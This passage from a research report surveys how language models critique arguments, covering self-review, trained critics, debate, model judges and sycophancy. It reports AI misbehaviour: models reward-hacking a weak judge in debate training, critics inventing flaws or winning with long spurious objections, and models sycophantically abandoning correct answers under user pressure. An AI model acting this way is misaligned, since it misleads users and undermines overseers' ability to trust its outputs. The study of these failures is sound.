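On a score that combines both columns, a review in a new conversation did clearly better than a second review in the old one, but not significantly better than a single review there. Song first reported an advantage over the single review too, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run whose records looked unreliable. The remaining records of these reviews are transcriptions that nobody can check against the model's raw output, so the experiment is suggestive at best. Some of the unmatched reports may also describe real problems that Song didn't plant.

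Evidence from programming supports the same conclusion but is also limited. In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), a model that had failed at a coding exercise switched to slower reasoning, either in the old conversation or in a new one. It solved 222 and 219 exercises in two runs with new conversations, and 216, 215 and 217 in three runs that kept the old one. The paper describes the benefit of starting a new conversation as likely but modest, and says its size is not established.

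A new conversation can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. If a model writes the Aunt Dahlia argument because it mistakes "all of Dahlia's beliefs are true" for a purely descriptive premise, a fresh copy will probably make the same mistake. It has no earlier answer to defend, but it has the same weights. Another run might catch the problem, because outputs vary. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that two fresh reviews by the same model together identified 42.7% of the planted errors.

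As a rough calculation from these figures, suppose a flawed argument contains one error about as hard to find as Song's, and a perfect judge upholds only genuine objections. One fresh review then has a 27.1% chance of detecting the error and no chance of a false alarm. The likelihood ratio of survival is 1/(1 − 0.271), or about 1.37, which raises 30% confidence in the argument to 37%. Two reviews raise it to about 43%.

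Philosophical flaws could be easier or harder to find than planted ones. In Song's data, the fresh reviewer found 48% of factual errors, but only 19% of omissions and 13% of cases where something didn't suit its intended setting. An unstated assumption in an argument is more like an omission than a factual error, so the average across error types may overstate how well models find flaws in their own philosophical arguments.

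### Training models to correct themselves

Developers can also train a model to correct its own answers, for example by showing it good corrections. But a model trained on corrections of an earlier model's mistakes may learn to fix those mistakes without learning to detect its own, Aviral Kumar of Google DeepMind told VentureBeat in *DeepMind's SCoRe shows LLMs can use their internal knowledge*. Models trained this way also tended to give their best answer first and not change it, even when it was wrong.

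*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced an alternative called SCoRe, which rewards a model for successfully correcting its own attempts. The first of two training phases makes the model less likely to stick with its first answer, and the second adds a bonus for improving on the earlier attempt. In the conference version, Kumar et al. (2025) report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6% on a set of mathematics problems and 9.1% on a set of programming problems.

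Over ten attempts at the mathematics problems, the untrained model never improved on its first attempt. The SCoRe model improved slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off.

Tsui found that the blind spot was close to zero in *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. It was sometimes negative, meaning that the models did slightly better when the error appeared to be their own. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which lets users switch reasoning on and off, shows the same effect within one model. With reasoning off, it recovered from an error in its own response 12% of the time. Adding "Wait" raised this to 87%, and switching reasoning on instead raised it to 84%.

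This is consistent with the finding that reasoning models still rate their own finished work too kindly. Tsui measured whether a model abandons a mistake while working out an answer, and Khullar and colleagues measured how it assesses an answer it has already given. A chatbot asked to criticise an essay it has written is in the second situation.

Some evidence suggests that the habit of self-correction carries over between subjects. More than 98% of the examples in Tsui's training experiment came from outside mathematics, yet the blind spot shrank on mathematics problems. The habit may therefore carry over to philosophy too. But rechecking an argument doesn't ensure that a model can identify its errors, and rewards like SCoRe's require known correct answers.

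### Where answers are harder to check

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the closest available test of self-correction on essays. It contains 1,000 problems from eleven fields. A third are in mathematics and statistics, but the set also includes essay questions from Korean universities and the California bar exam. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements for a good answer. Models could revise their answers over five turns, and another model, GPT-4.1, judged each answer against the checklist.

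Models improved very little on their own. The share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers that met every requirement rose from 29.5% to 31.3%, and GPT-5's share rose from 27.5% to 29.1%. When the researchers told the models which requirements they had missed, the shares reached 94.7% and 79.0%. When models received feedback on only half of the requirements, they corrected their answers on those but still struggled with the rest.

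Tyen and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023, in much weaker models and on much narrower questions. The newer results may overstate how good models are at repair, though. The researchers in that study built most of the checklists from model answers, so telling a model what it missed can give away part of the solution.

Law was a partial exception, with gains of 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but little improvement for GPT-5. Bar exam essays reward candidates for spotting every relevant issue, which might explain why a second look helps. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) also found that the benefit depends on the task in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* Models gained consistently when they could check an answer against explicit constraints, recheck a complex chain of reasoning, or weigh competing strategies in word games. By analogy, a model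 might do reasonably well at checking whether an argument uses a term in the same sense throughout, and worse at deciding whether a disputed premise is true.

RefineBench's checklists record what examiners wanted, so they serve as a kind of answer key. A new argument about consciousness has no such checklist, so the results show only how models do on essays with agreed standards. The tested models were also released in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

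The models in RefineBench could decide for themselves when an answer needed no more work, and on average they stopped between the third and fourth turns. An answer survived criticism in this sense when the model reported nothing left to fix, but that was almost no evidence that the answer was good. About 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers met the full checklist before any self-critique, and 31% did after the model had finished revising.

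## Models trained to criticise

Most chatbots learn to criticise arguments as a by-product of other training. Developers can also train a model, called a *trained critic*, specifically to find and describe flaws. This requires flawed texts and a rule for scoring the model's objections. Both affect how many real flaws the critic finds and how many it invents.

### Summaries and planted bugs

In early work at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to imitate human-written criticisms of short summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In one example, a summary describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that the summary should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

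To test whether such criticisms were useful, the researchers had people write summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other people then looked for flaws, and some of them were shown eight criticisms from the model. These reviewers found the deliberate flaw 45% of the time with the model's criticisms and 27% of the time without them. The help did not noticeably lower their standards, since the summaries' writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones.

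Saunders and colleagues also trained the same models to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a summary had a flaw. The models were better at recognising flawed summaries than at explaining what was wrong with them, and this gap did not clearly shrink as models got larger. A model that would judge an argument flawed may therefore fail to produce a convincing objection to it, so someone testing an argument could ask for a verdict as well as objections.

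In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used a four-step method to train a model called CriticGPT to review computer code.

1. Contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.
2. Contractors rated several critiques of the altered code.
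3. The researchers trained a *reward model* to predict those ratings.
4. They trained the critic by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model's weights so that outputs with high scores become more likely. Here the reward model supplied the scores.

The planted bugs made the ratings more reliable, because raters could check whether a critique mentioned a bug they already knew about. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

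Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each review. Raters also respond to style, so these preference rates don't measure how often the critiques caught bugs.

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how often this happened by generating 28 possible critiques and choosing among them with a bonus for each passage criticised. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques found more real bugs but also reported more false ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques found about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer.

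### Why critics learn to invent flaws

Suppose developers train a critic only on flawed texts and reward it whenever its objections include the real flaw. A longer list of objections is more likely to include the flaw, and the reward doesn't penalise false ones. The critic will learn to object to everything, and its false-alarm rate will approach 100%. Adding sound texts to the training and penalising the critic for rejecting them can improve its verdicts, but it may still give bad reasons for a correct verdict.

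The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this problem when it trained a critic of mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had experts score each proof as 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it was fatally flawed. The critic wrote an analysis and predicted the score. Apart from a requirement about format, its reward was:

reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

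A critic received the full reward for giving a fatally flawed proof a score of 0, even if every error it described was imaginary. The researchers therefore trained another model, a *meta-verifier*, to check whether the errors the critic described were real and justified its score. They multiplied the original reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an analysis full of invented errors received little reward.

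The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the critic had been rewarded in training for high ratings from the same meta-verifier, so some of the gain may come from analyses that score higher without being more accurate.

For the hardest competition problems, DeepSeek's system revised its proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed 64 separate checks. Human experts then assessed the best proofs. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, they judged 11 of the 12 solutions complete and found minor errors in the other. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and when a proof was incomplete, the model usually identified the real gaps. Surviving many rounds of criticism seems good evidence in this setting, although a few competitions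 are too small a sample to show how often a flawed proof would pass.

Another way to train a critic is to reward it when its advice helps. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one model answer school mathematics problems, a critic comment on the answers and the first model revise them. They used an answer key to determine the critic's reward. When the reward depended on whether the final answer was right, the critic became too cautious and tended to leave wrong answers alone. When most of the reward came from turning wrong answers into right ones, the critic became too aggressive and its comments also led to right answers being changed to wrong ones. Under each scheme, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

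Different rewards turned the same model into a critic that rarely objects and one that nearly always objects. Xi and colleagues got better results by training in two stages, first rewarding correct verdicts and then adding a reward for useful advice. *RefCritic* (2025) also combines rewards for correct judgements and successful revisions.

### How accurate trained critics are

The best figures on both kinds of error come from mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether a proof is valid. The critics in these experiments also judge the proof as a whole. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, collected 888 proofs written by models, mostly at undergraduate or doctoral level, and had experts mark any errors. They then trained a critic and tested it on 94 proofs not used in its training. In the table, each row adds a step to the row above.

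| Training or checking step | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 51.6% | 23.9% | 1.6 |
| Reward for correct verdicts | 67.3% | 34.5% | 2.0 |
| Reward for correct reasons too | 72.1% | 33.9% | 2.4 |
| More expert-marked proofs, most of them flawed | 79.8% | 43.2% | 2.8 |
| Extra sound proofs | 77.0% | 18.6% | 3.5 |
| Eight checks, all of which the proof must pass | 85.0% | 20.6% | 5.3 |

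Training on more flawed proofs made the critic reject more proofs, both sound and flawed. To correct this, the researchers had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added the repaired proofs that passed a further check to the training data. This more than halved the false-alarm rate and lowered the detection rate by less than three percentage points.

With the values in the last row, the formula for survival gives (1 − 0.206)/(1 − 0.850), or about 5.3. A reader who was 30% confident in a proof should be about 69% confident after it passes. The ratio is uncertain because there were only 94 test proofs. If the true detection rate were 80%, the ratio would be about 4 and the reader's confidence would rise to 63%.

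General-purpose models did less well. Over all 888 proofs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones and 21.1% of the valid ones, so a valid proof was about 3 times as likely to pass as an invalid one. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9% of the invalid proofs and 3.6% of the valid ones, which made a valid proof about 1.6 times as likely to pass. Newer models may do better. The test also left out many of the easy cases, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which repeated checks by a model had disagreed.

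GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% with adequate reasons, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons. Its verdicts were still informative without adequate reasons. It rejected about 41% of the invalid proofs it gave no adequate reason for rejecting, almost twice its rejection rate for valid proofs. This fits Saunders and colleagues' finding that models could detect more flaws in summaries than they could explain.

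In nearly all of its false alarms, GPT-5.5 was too strict, treating omissions that mathematicians consider normal, or harmless choices of notation, as serious errors. The errors it missed were mostly faulty inferences and gaps in the proof's structure, which a reader can often see only by following the whole argument.

#### Separating the search from the check

If longer lists of objections contain more real flaws but also more false ones, developers can have one component search widely and another discard the bad objections. Nie, Ye and colleagues built such a system, OSVerify, which they describe in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026). One component reads the whole proof, splits it into smaller and smaller pieces and looks for errors in each. The other takes the proposed errors one at a time and classifies each as unreal, minor or substantial. OSVerify rejects the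 proof if it classifies any error as substantial.

Checking a particular objection should be easier than judging a whole proof. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b ranked a good proof above a bad one with probability 0.68, and a good objection above a bad one with probability 0.90.

Nie and colleagues then measured how many invalid proofs the system could reject while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

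| Method, using gpt-oss-120b | Invalid Putnam solutions rejected | Invalid research-level proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated verdicts on the whole proof | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with further training for the checker | 89.6% | 62.3% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the last row gives a likelihood ratio of about 9 for the competition problems but only 2.5 for the research-level ones. A critic's ratio in one subject can therefore be a poor guide to its ratio in a harder one. The researchers also used the test results to set the cut-off for rejection, so the rates may be lower on new proofs. Still, the system found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, and authors have confirmed errors it found in their published papers.

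#### Critics that judge style

A critic can also do well in tests by learning what flawed proofs tend to look like. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple rule that called a proof right only if it contained three hyphens in a row and the problem didn't mention a triangle. The rule was correct 65% of the time on one widely used set of proofs, better than GPT-4.1. Models in that set often failed at geometry, and the models that wrote correct proofs most often used hyphens to separate sections.

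Mahdavi and colleagues trained a critic on proofs from the same collection, rewarding it for correct verdicts. It became much more accurate on a separate set of proofs. They also tested it on solutions to problems with numerical answers, where half of the solutions had the right answer. After training, the share of solutions with right answers that the critic passed fell from 67% to 17%. Among all the solutions it passed, the share with right answers rose from 60% to 63%.

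Because half the solutions were right, these figures give likelihood ratios of about 1.5 before training and 1.7 after. The trained critic accepted far fewer solutions, but its acceptance was only slightly better evidence that an answer was right. Some of its rejections of right answers may have been fair, since a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the critic had mostly learned to notice stylistic faults, such as missing justifications.

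### Debate

In a *debate*, one model defends an answer, another criticises it and a judge decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people or weaker models to supervise stronger ones. A judge who would have missed a flaw may recognise it when a critic points it out.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without extra training, on programming problems and on puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. After a round of replies, a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, other judges saw only the defence of the answer, an arrangement called *consultancy*.

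The researchers scored judges separately on how well they identified correct and incorrect answers, then averaged the two scores. The table shows how much higher the average was with debate than with consultancy, and how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer for themselves.

| Debating model and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judges' own checks, consultancy → debate |
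|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, although the first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. In those pairs, debate raised the detection rate by about 7 to 10 points and left the false-alarm rate roughly unchanged.

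Debate made no significant difference in the other two pairs. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had little to add. The judges also checked fewer answers themselves after receiving a critique, and tended to summarise the critique instead. Elasky and colleagues hypothesise, from only five pairs, that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge and the judge tests the critic's claims.

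In the three successful pairs, replies rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On these tasks, an author would gain more from one objection by a capable critic than from a long exchange about it.

#### Training models by debate

Developers can also use debate to train models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The reward was the judge's approval, and there was no answer key. When the model had no critic, the judge approved more and more of its answers while fewer of them were correct. The model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

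The researchers then trained the same model to play both author and critic. If the judge gave the author a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*. The author's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and didn't decline as training continued. Training with an answer key produced 77.3% accuracy.

This worked only with a limit on the length of objections. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every case, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which critics won with spurious objections. A critic rewarded for winning learns to persuade the judge, which means finding real flaws only if the judge is hard to fool.

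### Learning to criticise without an answer key

Philosophy lacks the confirmed errors that most of these critics learned from, and its lack of arguments confirmed to be sound may be a greater difficulty. When Nie and colleagues trained the part of OSVerify that checks objections, they could label every objection to a valid proof as mistaken. Nobody can do that for an argument about free will, because a new objection to even a respected argument might be right. Developers could teach a critic to detect flaws by planting them in philosophical arguments. But to teach it when not to object, they would need arguments known to be free of serious objections, and they have few. A philosophical critic trained mainly on flawed arguments would probably raise too many false alarms, as Kong and colleagues' critic did before they added sound proofs to its training data.

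One response is to let another model supply the reward. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three ways to do this for tasks without checkable answers. The judge model can rate the criticism alone, for qualities such as being specific and important. It can compare only the original and revised texts, but this may reward a useless criticism when the text improves for other reasons. Or it can use the original, the criticism and the revision together to judge whether the criticism identified a real weakness that the revision fixed. All three methods depend on the judge model's standards, so a judge with poor standards in philosophy would train a critic with the same standards.

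There is some evidence that critics can apply what they learn to other kinds of task. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and 24% of the time agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. When contractors re-rated answers previously called flawless without seeing any criticism, they reported a problem that serious only 6% of the time.

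This suggests that a critic trained on code can find flaws in other kinds of text, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and the criticism may have swayed the contractors. About three quarters of the critic's reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

Even in mathematics, a critic can fault a valid argument for relying on an unwritten convention. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a system that found the fatal error in all 10 invalid proofs but declined to pass 3 of the 11 valid ones. In one of these, a step required certain numbers to be greater than zero. The stated definition allowed them to equal zero, but specialists assume they don't. Philosophers also leave much unsaid, and they may disagree about which assumptions a reader should grant, so a literal-minded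 critic could reject many good arguments.

In economic theory, *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports similar false alarms from an AI reviewer, including demands for unnecessary generality. Its author worried more about missed errors, and called the reassurance from surviving the reviewer's criticism "evidence, not proof".

#### Learning to reconstruct arguments

Philosophy students often learn to evaluate an argument by writing out its premises, including the unstated ones, and showing how they lead to the conclusion. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this exercise also helps models. They collected 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspapers and other sources, about half of them written by models. An automated system reconstructed each argument, and a logic program checked whether the conclusion followed,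 except where the argument contained a formal fallacy. About 41% of the reconstructed premises were unstated in the original arguments.

The researchers trained small models on the reconstructions and then on seven critical-thinking tasks, such as comparing the quality of arguments, identifying an unstated assumption and deciding whether a legal argument was correct. Both main models did better on all seven tasks than versions trained on the tasks alone. For the larger model, Qwen3-8B, the score on legal arguments rose from 54.7 to 62.9, but the gains on the other tasks were less than four points. Two older sets of simpler reconstructions raised the legal score above 61, so most of that improvement did not depend on the new data.

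Training on argument reconstruction is the closest of these methods to ordinary philosophical practice, but the results are weak evidence that it helps a model find flaws. The researchers removed fallacious arguments from the training data because including them made the results worse. They explain that most arguments in the seven tasks contain no fallacies, so the tasks also provide little evidence of how well the models would detect one.

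Making an argument logically valid can also move its weakness into a new premise without exposing it. When an argument's premises make its conclusion only probable, the system adds the premise that if the others are true, the conclusion is true. The logic program will then accept the argument, as it would the Aunt Dahlia argument, but a critic still has to judge whether the added premise is true.

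## Who decides whether an objection succeeds

Even a good critic's objections count only if the judge upholds them. A *credulous* judge upholds bad objections and so rejects sound arguments, while a *dismissive* judge throws out good objections and so passes flawed arguments.

These errors cause different problems. Suppose a critic raises a genuine objection to 60% of flawed arguments and some bad objections to every argument, sound or flawed. A reader starts out 30% confident that an argument is sound.

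| Judge | Chance of upholding a genuine objection | Chance of upholding any bad objection | Share of arguments that survive | Confidence after survival | Confidence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 56% | 48% | 7% |
| Credulous | 90% | 60% | 25% | 48% | 24% |
| Dismissive | 20% | 2% | 90% | 33% | 6% |

Surviving the credulous judge is as good a sign that an argument is sound as surviving the careful one, because the bad objections eliminate the same proportion of sound and flawed arguments. Failing the credulous judge is little evidence of a flaw, since 60% of sound arguments fail too. With the dismissive judge, failure is strong evidence of a flaw, but survival barely raises confidence, because the judge passes most of the arguments whose flaws the critic caught. The calculation assumes that bad objections are equally persuasive against sound and flawed arguments,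 which may not hold in practice.

### Scoring objections to conceptual arguments

To measure a judge's errors, researchers need objections whose quality somebody has already assessed. The dataset by Cooper and colleagues that includes the Aunt Dahlia example provides this for conceptual questions. It contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Most of the positions come from books, blogs, forums and philosophy coursework, and models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them, and five other people rated some. Each critique has seven scores between 0 and 1:

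- *Centrality* is how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- *Strength* is how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.
- *Correctness* is the proportion of the critique that is true.
- *Clarity* is how precisely a reader can work out what the critique means.
- *Dead weight* is the proportion that has no bearing on the position.
- *Single issue* is whether the critique sticks to one point.
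- *Overall* is a judgement of the whole critique.

Suppose a position has two independent reasons for its conclusion, each with a 50% chance of being right and each sufficient on its own. Together they make the conclusion 75% likely. Refuting one reduces this to 50%, a loss of a third, so a critique of that reason has a centrality of about 1/3.

Cooper and colleagues multiply centrality by strength because raters can often divide the credit between them in more than one way. For example, a critique might say that approval voting, where people vote for as many candidates as they like, lacks an extremely important property. Approval voting does lack the property, but the property doesn't matter much. One rater might decide that the critique attacks something central but fails, and give it 1 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. Another might decide that it attacks something peripheral and succeeds,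 and reverse the scores. The product is 0.1 either way. It represents what fraction of their confidence someone who had found the position convincing should give up.

Bad objections don't usually weaken a good one, so nine bad objections and one good one count as much against a position as the good one alone. A judge who skims a long list and dismisses it because most of the objections are poor can therefore pass an argument that one of them refutes.

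The overall score is this product, adjusted for qualities such as insight and clarity. A score of 0.5 means that the critique poses a significant problem and has no extremely obvious answer. That is a natural cut-off for upholding an objection, but the dataset doesn't specify one, and a judge who used a different cut-off would pass different arguments.

### How a model misjudged the Aunt Dahlia objection

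The weak critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument mistakes the premise about what Dahlia believes for a moral claim. Someone who denies that anyone has moral obligations can still accept that Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. The human raters gave the critique full marks for centrality, since the argument would fail if that premise made a moral claim, but they rated its strength at 0, 0 and 0.1.

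Claude Opus 4 scored the critique 0.9 for strength and 0.9 overall. The model wrote that the premise is grammatically descriptive but "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content", and called this a well-known fallacy. Disguised moral premises are a common fault in arguments of this kind, and the model recognised the pattern without checking whether this premise fits it. Cooper and colleagues describe this kind of mistake, a wrong verdict reached without much thought, as fairly typical. Prompts that included worked examples made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

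The better critique correctly identifies the other premise, that all of Dahlia's beliefs are true, as a moral claim. Anyone who denies that moral obligations exist must reject that premise once they learn that Dahlia believes in one.

A judge that makes Opus 4's mistake is likely to reject sound arguments too. For example, an argument might conclude that the minister will say the death penalty is wrong, because most voters believe it is wrong and the minister always says what most voters believe. These claims are all descriptive, but if a critic objected that the first premise makes a moral claim, the judge would probably uphold the objection.

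### How accurate model judges are

Cooper and colleagues scored models mainly on how well they ranked critiques of the same position. A model's error on a pair is the difference between the two human scores if it orders them wrongly, half that difference if it ties them, and zero if it orders them correctly. GPT-5 had the lowest average error, at 0.080, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090, while random ratings had 0.173. Random ratings should produce about half the maximum possible error, so GPT-5's error was roughly 23% of the maximum.

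Extended reasoning lowered Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, but both changes are within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that the newer Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it reasoned before rating and 0.065 when it had to give a number immediately. This is compatible with the earlier result, because in 2025 even the models without extended reasoning wrote a short analysis before scoring. The newer test was small, so its figures are only roughly comparable with GPT-5's 0.080.

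The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. It now makes up 60% of a wider index that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, use to track models' reasoning on conceptual questions. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model's score on the dataset is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. In August 2026 the best models still scored well below that. On the wider index, Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91.

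Neither the ranking error nor the correlation shows whether a model upholds too many objections. If a judge added 0.4 to every correct score, its scores would rank the critiques perfectly and correlate perfectly with the experts' scores, but at a cut-off of 0.5 it would uphold many objections that pose no serious problem. In the 2025 tests, only a few leading models had a lower squared error against the experts' overall scores than a judge would get by giving every critique the dataset's average of just over 0.3.

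Bad objections seem to be especially hard for model judges to recognize when models wrote them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* looked at critiques that the human expert had scored 0.1 or lower. Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, gave the model-written ones an average score of 0.72 and scored 29% of them at 0.9 or higher. It gave the human-written ones an average of 0.62 and scored 10% of them at 0.9 or higher. The model may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for a good objection. Selection could explain part of the difference, because the dataset's builders deliberately included model-written critiques that other model judges had overrated or disagreed about.

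When a model is both critic and judge, this error makes it too quick to accept objections. Drucker and Mahowald similarly found that a model judge accepted about twice as many counterexamples to definitions as people did.

Training can reduce the problem. After training on a few hundred expert ratings, Qwen scored none of those poor critiques at 0.9 or above, and its ranking error fell enough to close about half the gap with Opus 4.8. The improvement held when the researchers reworded the critiques, so Qwen had not just memorised phrases, but it could still have relied on cues that survive rewording. Cooper and colleagues warn that a judge could do well on their dataset this way, because the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. The ranking scores are also noisy, because few positions in the dataset have a good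 spread of strong and weak critiques.

### Authors that give in

In a chat, the model that wrote an argument often also judges the objections to it. The user raises a doubt, and the model either defends the argument or concedes. Models are prone to *sycophancy*, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, so a concession may reflect the user's tone more than the quality of the objection.

In the FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer questions in seven classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies. A simulated user then challenged each answer without giving a reason, and the model could keep the answer or change it. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17%. The rate of change depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. Models changed their answers 23.5% of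 the time after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 57.3% of the time after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

Every model gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, so a concession was still some evidence that the answer was wrong. GPT-4 abandoned 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, while Claude 1.3 abandoned 71.4% and 59.9%. Someone who was 70% confident in an answer should have dropped to about 44% if GPT-4 gave it up, but only to about 66% if Claude 1.3 did. If a model yields to every challenge, it gives up sound and flawed arguments equally often, so its concessions aren't evidence against an argument.

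Newer models have the same problem. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested them with an argument instead of a bare expression of doubt. The researchers had models argue for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, then showed the argument to a model that had answered correctly, with no sign that a user disagreed. The seven models, which ran without extended reasoning, abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. Telling a model that it had written the opposing argument itself in an earlier session raised the rate for all seven, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Showing a chatbot its own earlier criticism may therefore make it concede more often.

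Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged only right answers, so those rates measure false alarms but not detections. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) covers challenges to both right and wrong answers. Under pushback, two small models abandoned about 42% of their right answers but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. They may also have replaced some wrong answers with other wrong answers, so the figures show that pushback did net harm but not how much a concession is worth as evidence.

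For current models, the kind of pressure matters as much as the amount. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models on 240 short moral cases. Because models sometimes change their verdicts unprompted, they compared each kind of pressure with a control in which the model answered again. When a user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control, but a mild challenge with no opposing verdict added only 4.7 points. The challenge had the larger effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, adding 21.7 points compared with 13.1 for the opinion.

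Models also yielded most on cases where their own answers had varied most between runs. Claude Sonnet 5 shifted by 25.5 points over all the cases, but by 91.7 points on the ten with the most variation. Models' answers about disputed philosophical arguments probably vary a lot too.

Claude Opus 5 did not back down on the moral cases, no matter how unsettled its own answers were. Any concession it made would therefore be stronger evidence, but the cases had no answer key, so we can't tell whether it was right to hold firm. A model that never gave up its argument would dismiss even sound objections. On arithmetic problems, where Huang and Zhang knew the answers, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any working. A concession is therefore better evidence when the model explains which step of the argument fails.

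A user can also have a model decide whether an objection succeeds, rather than leaving that to the argument's author. Nikeghbal and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Khashabi in which models often deferred to a counterargument in conversation, even though they could identify the correct response when they saw both responses side by side. The user could start a new conversation and present the argument and the objection as two texts to compare, without revealing which side they favour.

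### Flaws that nobody can locate

Even a careful judge can rule only on objections that a critic manages to state. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described *obfuscated arguments*, in which both sides of a debate know that an argument contains a flaw but neither can find it without an impractical amount of computation.

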